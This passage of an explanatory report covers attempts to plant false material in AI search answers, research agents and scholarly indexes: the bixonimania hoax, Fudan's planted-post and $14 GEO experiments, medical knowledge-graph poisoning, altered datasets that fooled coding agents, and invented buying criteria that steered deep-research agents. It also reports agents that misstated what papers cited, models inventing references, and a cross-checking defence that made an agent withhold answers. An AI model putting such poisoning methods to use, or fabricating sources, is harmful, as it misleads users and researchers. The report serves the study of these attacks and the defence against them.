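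The paper found that patients with severe dark circles spent an average of 6.6 hours a day looking at screens, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. The invented disease, supposedly caused by blue light, offered a ready explanation for this difference. The paper's measurements did not depend on the disease, and the sentence mentioning it was unnecessary.

Smithsonian magazine infers that researchers who cited the preprints had not read them. That is the most likely explanation, but even the abstract should have revealed the fabrication, because it mentions skin types Q and Z, which are not on the Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists routinely use. Banchhor and colleagues may have found the reference through a search engine, a chatbot or another paper. If a chatbot suggested it, the false claim passed from the web through an AI tool into a journal, but nobody has shown that this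 happened. The peer reviewers evidently did not check the reference either.

*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it and eight days before the *Nature* article. During those 16 months, a fabricated paper had a real citation from a peer-reviewed journal. In the cases of Ike Antkare, Larry the cat and the Granada researchers, people planted documents to create citations, whereas here a genuine paper cited a planted document.

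The first citation can affect a ranking more than any later one if the ranking gives each additional citation less weight, as the illustrative formula above does. Even one citation would also get the preprint past a filter that ignores references from uncited documents, and a retraction does not necessarily remove that citation from an index.

These effects remain hypothetical because Osmanovic Thunström's experiment tested whether chatbots would believe planted text, not how it affected citation counts. The team did not report whether the real works in its reference lists gained citations in any index, or whether the citation from *Cureus* raised the preprint in search results. The papers' citation counts cannot have influenced the chatbots that described bixonimania on 13 April, because the papers were not yet online.

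### The risk to patients

The jokes in the preprints could alert readers that the disease was invented, but a person who asks a chatbot about sore eyes sees only the answer. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* claims that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, and that most patients recover after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light. Conjunctivitis can be a bacterial infection, and someone who had it might have bought glasses instead of seeing a doctor if a chatbot had repeated these claims.

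The length of the experiment made this more likely. The Granada researchers ended and disclosed their experiment within six weeks, but the bixonimania preprints stayed online for almost two years, long after the team had its main result. The longer test did show that the invented disease could enter a journal, which a short test would have missed. But it also meant that *Cureus* readers could come across bixonimania as an established condition, with a reference that looked like evidence from a randomised trial.

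Alex Ruani, who studies misinformation at University College London, called the case "a master class" in how false information spreads and worried that the scientific process had failed to filter it out. Preprints.org took ten days to approve *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, by Izgubljenovic and colleagues, according to its record of the paper. A search of the text for the words "made up" would have been enough to stop it at that stage.

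## Posts about invented topics on ten AI search platforms

The first bixonimania posts were all on one blogging site, so the experiment could not show whether another website would have worked equally well. In March and April 2026, six researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai compared websites by posting articles about invented and obscure topics. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of ten AI search platforms cited posts about an invented engineering concept within a week. But no platform cited any of the 40 articles the team put on a self-hosted website.

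In this study, a "citation" is a link from an AI-written answer to a web page. It does not count toward anyone's citations in Google Scholar or Scopus. These links also don't accumulate, since the same platform may link to other pages if asked the same question the next day.

### Favourite sources that are open to anyone

Liu and colleagues first had to find out which websites the platforms tended to cite. They asked each platform 120 questions about products, technical details, news and opinions, roughly half in Chinese and half in English. The answers contained 17,211 links to 6,356 domains. Grok supplied more than a third of the links, averaging 52 per question, compared with fewer than seven for Qwen.

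Some platforms relied on a few sources much more than others did. The top twenty domains for Wenxin, Baidu's chatbot, received 70.8% of its links, while DeepSeek's top twenty received 20.5%. Wenxin's most-linked source was Baijiahao, a publishing service that Baidu also owns, which received a fifth of Wenxin's links. ChatGPT's was Wikipedia, with 3.2%. Doubao, which belongs to ByteDance, gave 25.9% of its links to ByteDance's own sites, 13.5 times their share on the other platforms.

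On average, two platforms shared only about six of their top twenty domains, so a manipulator would have to choose a site with a particular platform in mind.

Ordinary users could post on about 13 of a typical platform's top twenty domains. To see how easily, the team tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing sites and to publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. Fifteen sites had low or medium barriers to both registration and posting, and 18 published new posts within minutes or without any visible review. Medium, which hosted the bixonimania posts, required only an email address. But Reddit expected new users to earn points from other users first, and Toutiao, a Chinese news site, required at least 1,000 followers.

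### Tracing a claim back to a post

Liu and colleagues put distinctive names and numbers in their posts so that they could tell whether an answer drew on them. The posts claimed that an invented concept, the Cactus Gravity Protocol, reduced bubble formation in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%, and cited white paper SOFDI-WP-2026-0371 from an institute that does not exist. An answer that includes this figure or the white paper's number almost certainly drew on the posts.

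Before publishing, the team checked that the markers did not appear in web searches or in the platforms' answers. For the invented concept, it required that fewer than 5% of the platforms give a substantive answer beforehand, which meant none of the ten could.

Markers also show whether a platform used a post or only linked to it. An answer can link to a page without using its claims, or repeat the claims without a link.

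### Results by type of topic

The researchers wrote about three topics: the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented split keyboard, and the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. For the debate, the marker was a made-up report that AI already completes 91.3% of junior developers' tasks. ChatGPT drafted the articles, and the researchers edited them, adding statistics, quotations, and other apparent signs of authority. They published one article per topic on each of nine sites, then asked all ten platforms five questions about each topic every day for a week.

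Of the 1,004 answers, 176 (17.5%) linked to one of the posts and 75 (7.5%) contained a marker. The results differed greatly among the three topics.

| Topic | Platforms that linked to a post | Answers with a link, after the first link | Answers with a marker, after the first link | Answers with a link, whole week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 | 129 of 205 (63%) | 66 of 205 (32%) | about 37% |
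| Invented keyboard | 3 | 31 of 85 (36%) | 4 of 85 (5%) | about 9% |
| Debate about programmers | 3 | 16 of 85 (19%) | 3 of 85 (4%) | about 5% |

The middle columns include only platforms that linked to a post on the topic, starting from the day of each platform's first link. This makes the posts look more successful than they would to someone who asked on a random day. The last column corrects for this by dividing the same links by the 350 answers expected for each topic. Its figures are slightly too low because 46 of the 1,050 expected answers are missing.

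Qwen and DeepSeek never linked to posts about the invented concept. The other eight platforms did, but they used the posts differently. After Doubao found the posts, it repeated a marker in 23 of 35 answers. Perplexity linked to them in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated a marker. ChatGPT linked to them in seven of 20 answers and repeated a marker in two.

Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest that existing discussion of programmers' jobs diluted the effect of their posts, but the comparison rests on one topic of each type. The keyboard was as new to the web as the Cactus Gravity Protocol, yet it did much worse, perhaps because questions about choosing a keyboard also bring up pages about real ones. The team acknowledges that it could not isolate a single cause, because the topic, the competition and the kind of question all changed together.

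The team then tested ten more invented topics, including a TV show, a snack shop and a theme park, with only three posts each. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one answer. Overall, 680 of 2,100 answers (32.4%) linked to a post, and 604 (28.8%) contained a marker. Posts about an invented toy and an invented smart-home device each appeared as links in more than a fifth of the answers, so the keyboard's 9% may be unusually low for a fake product. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the platforms apparently misread.

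The results for these ten topics confirm that a few posts can be enough to affect an answer when nobody else has written about the subject. They don't show how many posts it would take to change an answer about a well-studied drug, for example.

### Extra posts and deleted posts

Extra posts seemed to bring diminishing returns. The team published between one and 20 articles about each of six invented topics on Sohu, a Chinese media site. The topic with one article received 24 links, the topic with two received 61, and the topic with 20 received 128, about five times as many as the topic with one. Because the topics were different, some of the increase may have nothing to do with the number of articles.

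Deleting the posts did not immediately remove them from the answers. The team deleted its first 27 articles after 11 days and kept asking questions for four more days. Doubao still linked to the deleted articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol on all four. Google Scholar has also kept counting citations from deleted papers, for much longer than this test lasted.

### Forty posts on a self-hosted website

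The Granada researchers posted their six documents on a simple web page. The closest experiment in the Fudan study used five real but little-known travel destinations. For each destination, the team wrote two articles of similar length and structure that made conflicting claims. For example, one article recommended a place for its cheap sturgeon meals, while the other warned of oil pollution near the shore. The team put one article on a site that the platforms often linked to and the other on a site that they rarely or never linked to. If only the article on the often-linked site appeared in the answers, the team kept adding articles to the other site.

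The article on the favoured site appeared first in all five cases. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 articles before any platform linked to one or repeated its markers. The least successful, a self-hosted WordPress site, had no links within a week, even with 40 articles.

This is strong evidence that the choice of site can matter more than the number of posts, but weak evidence about self-hosted websites in general, because the team tried only one, for one destination. The team also warned against using the numbers as a conversion rate. A week may also have been too short for the platforms' crawlers to find the site, since Google Scholar took 25 days to index the Granada documents.

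The test was also easier for the Granada documents, because Google Scholar only had to index them. The platforms had to select the WordPress articles over other pages about the same destination, including the team's own article on a favoured site, so they could have indexed all 40 without ever selecting one.

### A hot-dog contest on a personal website

BBC journalist Thomas Germain had much more success with his own website in early 2026. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes posting an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on the site, which had little traffic. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claims. Anthropic's Claude did not, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

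The outcomes most likely differed because of competition. Gizmodo notes that Google's data showed no search interest in Germain's topic, which made it easy for one page to dominate, whereas the WordPress articles were about real places that other people had written about. Germain's site may also have been older and better known to crawlers, since he is a working journalist, but neither report gives its history.

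An accidental follow-up supports the explanation about competition. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that ranked her first in a supposedly later contest in Paris, but the AI tool still named Germain as champion. Germain told Scientific American that his claim probably had more support by then, because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it, even though the BBC article explained that it was false. Unlike his page, which had started with no rivals, hers had to compete with his and the coverage of it.

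When Gizmodo checked later, Google's AI Overview answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT described the story as misleading or humorous when pressed for real information. But Germain had also invented a list of traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, and when Scientific American's host searched for it during the interview, AI Overview presented the officers as real. As with bixonimania, publicity may have led to corrected answers only about the hoax that was in the news.

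### Whether a university website has an advantage

According to its spam policies, Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain. Google also uses its ordinary ranking systems to find pages for its AI answers, according to its guide for website owners. A new page on a university website would therefore probably start with some of the university's good reputation, an advantage that a page on an unknown website would lack.

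This is an inference, because neither Germain nor the Fudan team posted the same text on both a university website and an unknown one. It applies most directly to Google's web search and AI answers. Google Scholar has its own rules, although Beel and Gipp suspected in 2010 that it also accepted unknown papers only from trusted websites.

The Fudan results do not settle the matter either, because Liu and colleagues classified sites by how often the platforms linked to them, not by reputation. Platforms may favour Sohu because it is large, crawlers visit it often or its pages are easy to process. A respected university website that the platforms seldom link to could do worse than a busy blogging site.

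Scammers seem to believe that respected domains help them get fake customer-service numbers into AI answers. The security company ZeroFox found a campaign that put PDFs with such numbers on American university and government websites. Gizmodo covered a similar report by another security company, Aurascape, in which Perplexity and Google's AI Overview gave out scam numbers, but Gizmodo's own quick test did not reproduce the problem. The campaign ZeroFox found also used the book site Goodreads, where anyone can post, so it doesn't show how much the university domains contributed.

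Google's rule against borrowing a website's reputation applies to pages by outsiders that appear on a site mainly to exploit its ranking. One of Google's examples is an educational site with sponsored reviews of payday loans. The rule less clearly covers researchers who post documents on their own university's website, as the Granada group did. It exempts forums and other sites designed for users' posts, but Google's general policies forbid attempts on any site to manipulate its AI answers.

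A manipulator can also add text to a page that AI tools already use. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, using AI agents that search many web pages and write a report. The agents kept returning to the same Reddit and Wikipedia pages for different questions on a topic. Adding as few as 13 words to one such page could get the added text cited in 38% to 51% of the reports on the topic. The manipulator does not need a website, because the added text benefits from the page's existing place in the search results.

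### Paid placement for $14

Companies now sell this kind of influence as generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means getting a client's material into AI-written answers. Some GEO is ordinary marketing, such as making accurate product pages easier to find. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, with advertised starting prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Most offered to write content and monitor AI answers, and some also offered to post the content on several websites.

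The team bought one vendor's cheapest service for $14. Its members posed as researchers who wanted more attention for a recent publication and supplied details of an invented imaging technique called PedoSAT photoacoustic cryo-microtomography. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese sites. An hour later, Doubao linked to one of the Sohu posts and repeated its markers.

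The vendor used accounts that had posted about unrelated businesses. Four of the posts were on Toutiao, whose follower requirement keeps out new accounts. A site's rules for newcomers may therefore offer little protection against a company that already has accounts there.

One purchase is not enough to show how often GEO works, and the team confirmed a result only on Doubao. The purchase cost far less than the $300 that Ibrahim and colleagues paid for 50 citations in Google Scholar, but Doubao could stop linking to the Sohu post at any time.

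Chinese state television staged a similar demonstration in March 2026. An industry insider used a program called Liqing GEO to publish more than a dozen articles about the Apollo-9, a nonexistent smart wristband. China Daily reports that its invented features included "quantum-entanglement sensors" and that two AI models recommended it within hours. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) says it took days. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) says one chatbot soon recommended the device and several others did so three days later. As with the Cactus Gravity Protocol, there was no genuine coverage of the Apollo-9 to compete with the fake articles, though questions about wristbands in general would have brought up real products.

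404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that Reddit moderators and Wikipedia editors have also noticed a flood of promotional text aimed at AI tools. Some of it presumably comes from GEO companies, but moderators can't see who paid for a post.

### Proposed safeguards

Liu and colleagues recommend several defences but did not test any of them. An AI search platform could limit how many of an answer's sources come from one website. This would do little against the PedoSAT posts, which were spread over five sites, and could harm answers to specialised questions that only a few sites cover well.

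Platforms could also give less weight to new posts on sites where anyone can publish. This would have slowed the $14 campaign, whose posts were an hour old when Doubao used one. But it would also delay accurate reports of recent events, and it might not help with an invented topic if the planted posts are the only pages about it.

Another option is to look for suspicious patterns, such as nearly identical posts on several sites within minutes, or accounts that suddenly change subject. The PedoSAT campaign showed some of these patterns. Such patterns would be much harder to spot in a 13-word addition to an old Reddit page, and Zhang and colleagues found that simple anomaly detection did not reliably identify their added text. Liu and colleagues caution that nobody knows how often such checks would flag honest authors.

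On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover AI answers. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) describes this as an application of existing rules. Google also tells website owners that fake mentions across the web are less useful than they seem. The Fudan results from April partly support this. Once Google's AI search had found the posts about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, it linked to them in 15 of 33 answers but repeated a marker in only two. In the Sohu experiment, it linked to articles only on the topics that had the fewest. That might reflect a filter against mass-produced pages or differences between the topics.

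The team reported its findings to all ten platforms, and six acknowledged them. It expects the exact percentages to change as the platforms update their software, but considers their reliance on easily accessible websites a more lasting problem. The team wrote the 120 questions itself because the platforms do not publish what users ask. For ethical reasons, it avoided health, finance and politics, where false answers could do the most harm. A planted post on those subjects would also usually have to compete with many genuine sources.

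## Fabricated abstracts and altered datasets in automated research

The chatbots in the bixonimania and Fudan experiments mostly repeated claims from planted text. Other software combines many sources to draw its own conclusions, such as which drugs might treat a disease or whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Planted material can lead such software to a false conclusion that no single document contains.

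### One fabricated abstract among 3.8 million

To search for treatments, some biomedical researchers use a knowledge graph, a database of relations that software extracts from papers. Each drug, disease or gene is a node, and each relation, such as "treats" or "inhibits", is a link between two nodes. A second program uses the pattern of links to rank drugs by likely relevance to a disease, including drugs that no paper has connected with it.

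Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, tested whether one fake abstract could change such a ranking. They built a graph of 59,927 drugs, diseases and genes from the abstracts of 3,818,528 medical papers. For each test, they chose a drug to promote and a target disease. Their program picked a false relation that would bring the two closer in the graph and used ChatGPT to help write an abstract containing it. They then added the abstract to the real ones, rebuilt the graph and ranked the drugs again.

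The tests covered 400 pairs, combining 80 drugs that often appear in the literature with five random diseases each. One abstract moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. In a separate test, the team added a false link straight to the graph, without an abstract, and the share of drugs in the top ten rose from 1.9% to 64.3%. (The two percentages probably have different bases, since the team regarded a direct link as the most that an abstract could achieve.)

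One link can matter this much because the average node had only about ten links. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote, and larger, more varied graphs were harder to manipulate. This fits the Fudan results, in which planted posts did best on topics that nobody else had written about.

Yang and colleagues also tried to filter out suspicious links, but the fake abstracts still worked well at the low and medium settings. The strictest setting weakened them, but it also removed many real links and made the rankings less accurate. A second filter, which used GPT-4 to judge the abstracts themselves, let 78.2% of the fakes through even at a strict setting.

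To compare sources, the team built another graph from a year of preprints on the biology server bioRxiv and cut the main graph, which came from the biomedical database Medline, down to the same number of nodes. The preprint graph was easier to manipulate at every filter setting when the aim was to promote a drug for one disease, but only at the lowest setting when the aim was to promote it for all diseases.

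The team attributed the Medline graph's resistance to the higher quality of peer-reviewed papers. But Medline also covers far more papers, so its graph may have had more links per node, which would reduce the influence of each false link. The comparison also doesn't measure how well peer review keeps fakes out, because the team put the fake abstracts directly into both collections.

Citation counts played no part in any of this. For the ranking across all diseases, though, the team used PageRank, a method that Google made famous for ranking web pages by the links pointing to them. Here the links were the extracted relations. PageRank gives a node v the score

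PR(v) = (1 − λ)/N + λ × Σ PR(u)/O(u)

where N is the number of nodes, λ is a constant between 0 and 1, and the sum covers every node u that points to v. O(u) is the number of links leaving u, so each node divides its influence among the nodes it points to. A false relation therefore raises a drug's score much as a planted citation raises a paper's count. Promoting a drug for all diseases with a single abstract was much harder than promoting it for one.

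Later experiments targeted graphs that language models search when answering questions. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), changing 48 of 94,496 words in the source texts produced wrong answers chosen by the attacker, with a success rate of 93.1%. *KEPo* (2026) reports that false claims written as updates to established knowledge also misled models that search these graphs, including on a medical collection.

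Medical researchers have proposed knowledge graphs as a safeguard. NYU Langone describes a system that checks language models' answers against such a graph. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its precision was 81.3%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, so about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless. But software builds these graphs from the literature, as Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) point out in *Distributed Denial of Science*, so fake papers could corrupt them too.

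### Altered datasets in public repositories

Researchers increasingly let AI agents find and analyse public datasets. Gyevnár and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University altered copies of real datasets, rather than fabricating papers, and tested whether agents would find the copies and adopt the false results.

The five topics were hiring discrimination, immigration and fertility in Europe, traffic stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation. The real data on traffic stops, for example, ended in mid-2018, and the team added invented records up to the end of 2024. The team made two versions of each dataset, one contradicting the real finding and one exaggerating it, and wrote a description to support each false result.

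Three agents researched the topics: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). One author altered the data and another wrote the requests, which did not mention any dataset. With three wordings of each request and five repetitions, there were 3 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 450 runs.

The team stored the false data in private repositories on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework to keep it off the public web. The agents searched these sites through a program that used the team's login and labelled the private datasets as public. The team told the agents to try this program before searching the rest of the web, which may have made the altered datasets easier to find than they would be in practice. In spot checks, agents also looked for datasets without this instruction, but the checks did not show how often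 they would have found the altered ones.

A run counted as a full success for the manipulator if false results reached the agent's statistics or conclusions without any caveat or sign of detection. It was a partial success if the agent added a caveat or noticed a problem but attributed it to honest error. All other runs counted as failures, including those in which the agent never found the dataset. A language model scored the runs, and its scores agreed well with a human's on a sample of 45.

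The manipulation fully succeeded in 223 runs (49.56%) and partly succeeded in another 44. The agents flagged a problem in only 27 runs (6.0%), and in 23 of those they suspected a mistake instead of manipulation. Gemini had the highest rate of full success, at 62.0%, followed by Claude at 55.3% and Codex at 31.3%. The two opposite versions of the data worked about equally well.

Since false statistics alone could count as a full success, 49.56% is not the share of reports with a false conclusion. That share was 61.3% for a one-sentence request and 26.7% for a long one that asked for a critical analysis. The critical request did not make the agents reliably better at spotting altered data, but they downloaded it less often and more often decided that it did not suit the question.

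All five topics were social questions on which researchers disagree or the evidence is incomplete. Agents might be harder to mislead about well-established facts in medicine or physics, though altered data in those fields might be harder to recognise.

The team did not inflate any dataset's downloads, stars or citations, but noted that this would be easy because three of the four sites count downloads by a dataset's own owner. One agent falsely claimed that a peer-reviewed paper that cited the original dataset also cited the altered one. Another described an altered dataset as preregistered, which would mean that researchers had published their plan before collecting the data. Some agents questioned the genuine dataset because of criticism of its methods in the altered dataset's description.

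### Checking data before using it

Gyevnár and colleagues then tested two safeguards in another 450 runs, using the one-sentence requests. The first told the agent to act as a rigorous and critical scientist. The second added an audit of each dataset's origins. In the audit, the agent looked for papers citing the dataset, signs of popularity, statistical oddities and conflicts with related datasets, and considered whether someone might have manipulated the data.

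| Safeguard | Agent used the altered data | Full or partial success | Agent flagged a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 77.3% | 8.0% |
| Instruction to be critical | 80.7% | 55.3% | 30.7% |
| Instruction and audit | 40.0% | 8.7% | 77.3% |

No runs with the audit were full successes, compared with 16.7% of runs with the critical instruction alone. The audit wrongly advised against genuine datasets in three cases (2.0%).

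Conflicts with related datasets were the strongest predictor of a high-risk rating, followed by statistical oddities. Citing papers and popularity were weaker predictors. This is only indirect evidence of which checks work best, because the agents based the overall rating on the same five checks. The team also did not test the audit against a manipulator who knew about it and had removed the oddities or bought downloads.

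### A false source among dozens of sound ones

Deep research agents search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 security studies of these and similar systems. None tested planted material from start to finish on a commercial deep research product.

The review describes citation laundering, in which a false claim gains credibility from the sound citations around it. If a report has 40 citations, one of them to a planted page, a reader who checks three at random has a 7.5% chance of picking the planted page. Otherwise, the reader finds three sound sources and probably trusts the whole report more.

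Opening the planted page may not help either, since it does contain the claim. Software that checks citations, such as OpenScholar's final check, has the same weakness. If someone then publishes the report online, other agents can find it and cite it as another source.

Comparing sources may not expose a fabrication, because a manipulator can plant several that agree. Bi and colleagues, cited by Luo and colleagues, tested ten search agents and found that they became worse at recognising suspicious evidence when planted pages supported one another. Agents told to verify claims checked more, but they rarely corrected a claim they had already accepted.

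Citation laundering does not depend on citation counts, so it can work even if the planted page has no citations in any scholarly index.

### An invented criterion for choosing a product

Luo and colleagues also ran their own experiment on invented consumer products instead of papers. For each of 20 categories, such as robot vacuum cleaners, they made up five products and scored them on four ordinary criteria. One product was clearly the best, and the manipulator aimed to promote the third-best.

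A language model wrote 18 ordinary web pages about each category, or six in a version meant to represent little-discussed topics. The search engine ranked pages only by how well their words matched the query, not by citations or popularity. An agent searched in three rounds, basing later searches on what it had read, and then wrote a short report naming the best product.

The team compared three kinds of manipulation, each using three planted pages. The first praised the promoted product, and the second added an instruction for AI tools to recommend it. In the third, which the team calls agenda seeding, one page was a buying guide that introduced an invented criterion without mentioning the product. The other two pages reported that the product did very well on that criterion.

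| Planted pages | Promoted product ranked first, 18 ordinary pages | Promoted product ranked first, 6 ordinary pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Praise | 0% | 6% |
| Praise and an instruction to AI tools | 5% | 1% |
| Invented criterion | 16% | 28% |

Each figure comes from 100 runs. Without planted pages, the agent always chose the best product. Praise had little effect because most of the other pages contradicted it. But none of them contradicted the invented criterion, because none of them mentioned it. Nearly every report included the criterion.

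The team designed the guide to steer the agent's research plan, and the agent searched for the invented criterion in 72% to 88% of runs. This steering seems to have mattered less than the criterion itself. In a test of two models with 18 ordinary pages, the promoted product came first in 12.5% of runs with all three fabricated pages and in 10.0% when the team removed only the guide.

The models also differed. With six ordinary pages, Qwen3.8-Flash chose the promoted product in 47.5% of runs, Kimi-K3 in 30.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 7.5%. DeepSeek mentioned the criterion in every report but seldom based its ranking on it. All three ran with reasoning mode off, and the collection of pages was tiny compared with the web, so the percentages do not predict how often commercial products would fail.

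A scientific equivalent might be a made-up measure on which a favoured treatment scores well. Nobody in this experiment tried that, and an agent that knows a field's usual measures might ignore a new one.

### Why most of the defences failed

According to Luo and colleagues, existing defences rest on assumptions that a manipulator can violate. Some look for hidden instructions, but planted claims need not contain any. Others assume that most of the retrieved evidence is honest, or that respected websites are hard to manipulate. They tested four defences against the invented criterion, using Qwen and DeepSeek, and each figure below is based on 160 runs.

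| Defence | Promoted product ranked first, with planted pages | Best product ranked first, without planted pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% |
| Removing pages with instructions to AI tools | 20.0% | 100% |
| Blocking searches that stray from the question | 20.0% | 100% |
| Telling the agent to cross-check sources | 8.8% | 86.2% |
| Marking evidence that traces back to one website | 15.0% | 100% |

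Cross-checking helped most, but partly by making the agent overcautious. Even without any planted pages, the agent named no winner in 12.5% of runs. The last defence, which the team designed, did not cause this problem but was easy to evade. When the team mentioned the invented criterion on two websites instead of one, the defence lowered the rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%.

The dataset audit did much better, probably because an agent can compare an altered dataset with genuine data on the same subject. An invented criterion has no genuine counterpart, so the agent has to judge whether the criterion matters.

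## Invented references and authors already in scholarly indexes

Much of the fabricated material in scholarly indexes got there without anyone planning to mislead an AI tool. Authors paste in references that a chatbot made up, and fake journals publish generated papers to look established. An index processes this material just as it would a planted document, so it can distort searches too.

### Fabricated references in biomedical papers

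Maxim Topaz of Columbia University became interested in phantom references after nearly publishing one himself. He told the Chinese reporter 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that a chatbot he had asked to polish a commentary had added a reference to a paper that did not exist. He missed it when he checked the references, but a journal editor caught it.

Topaz's team then examined 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The team's software searched for each reference in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted it as fabricated if it was in none of them, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The software found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, in 2,810 papers.

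The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to about 57 in early 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) confirms that these figures count references, not affected papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 to one in 277, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). One in 277 is about 36 per 10,000, so an affected paper in early 2026 had about 1.6 fabricated references on average.

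Review articles had a rate of 16.7 per 10,000, compared with 10.6 for other papers. The interview with Topaz describes these as rates of fabricated references, but they are almost certainly rates of affected papers, meaning those with at least one fabricated reference. The whole collection had 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which would be possible under the interview's description only if nearly every paper were a review. It had 11.4 affected papers per 10,000, which fits a collection in which most papers aren't reviews. Reviews have longer reference lists, so an individual reference in a review may be no more likely to be fabricated than one in another paper.

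Topaz put the system's accuracy at 91%. That figure presumably refers to the references the system flagged, since a 9% error rate across all 97.1 million would have produced millions of false alarms. If so, about 360 of the 4,046 references were not fabricated.

The team did not measure how many fabricated references it missed. The number could be large, because the software skipped the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, and a paper that doesn't exist would not normally have one. A Retraction Watch commenter suspected that publishers' software had attached real papers' identifiers to many of the fakes the team caught.

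The increase began in mid-2024, about when chatbot-assisted papers would have started to appear in large numbers. But the audit could not establish the cause, and paper mills (companies that sell fake papers) may also have contributed. Topaz thinks many cases are honest mistakes, since 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. That explanation is harder to believe for a 2025 surgery paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

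The data end in February 2026, so it is also unclear whether the rate is still rising. In November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". But better chatbots would not remove the references already in print, and publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit.

### Invalid references in computer science

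Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security venues. Their program extracted the references and searched for their titles in DBLP (a computer science bibliography), Google Scholar and the wider web. It flagged a reference if the closest title it found was no more than 90% similar.

The program flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen people spent about a month checking them by hand and confirmed 739 as invalid, so 71% of the flags were not confirmed. The invalid references were in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total. The share of affected papers averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

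ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so some of the earlier cases probably had other causes, such as authors copying one another's mistakes. In the team's survey, which had only 94 valid responses, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

Language models can supply the false references. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for citations, the models invented between 14% and 95% of them. Searching the web helps but does not solve the problem. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025 and found that 3% to 13% of the links these systems cited had probably never existed.

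### False alarms from the detecting software

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter of Bakırçay University reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any source. After a reader asked about the numbers, İlter corrected the figure to 0.14% in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026).

The original software had read the references from PDFs, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the words that followed, so correct identifiers looked invented. It had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Of the 939 supposed phantoms, İlter traced 731 to entries in the papers' source files, and none of these was fabricated.

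For the new audit, İlter read the references from the source files and found that 13 of the 9,012 were fabricated, 11 of them in two papers. Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which mix details of real publications with invented ones. Two of these nine gave the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so software that only checks whether an identifier works would have accepted them.

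The new audit's first automated pass produced 49 candidates, of which only five were fabricated. It missed eight other fabrications because their titles resembled those of real papers. İlter found these by also examining every partial match, with an AI assistant preparing the verdicts.

| Audit | References checked | Fabricated or invalid | Share | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz's team | 97.1 million | 4,046 | 1 in 24,000 | About 9% of flagged references; missed cases unknown |
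| Xu and colleagues | 2.2 million | 739 | 1 in 3,000 | 71% of flags, removed by hand; missed cases unknown |
| İlter, second audit | 9,012 | 13 | 1 in 700 | First pass found 5 of 13, with 44 false alarms |

The shares are not directly comparable, because the audits covered different fields and counted different things. İlter's correction doesn't undermine the two larger audits, because Topaz's team took references from structured files instead of PDFs, and Xu's team removed false alarms by hand. But Xu's team compared only titles, so they would have missed a reference that combined a real title with invented authors.

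Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes another investigation that limited its use of a language model to avoid false accusations. The model was used to clear references missing from academic databases, but never to label one as fake, and people checked the references that it did not clear.

### A made-up article with more than a thousand citations

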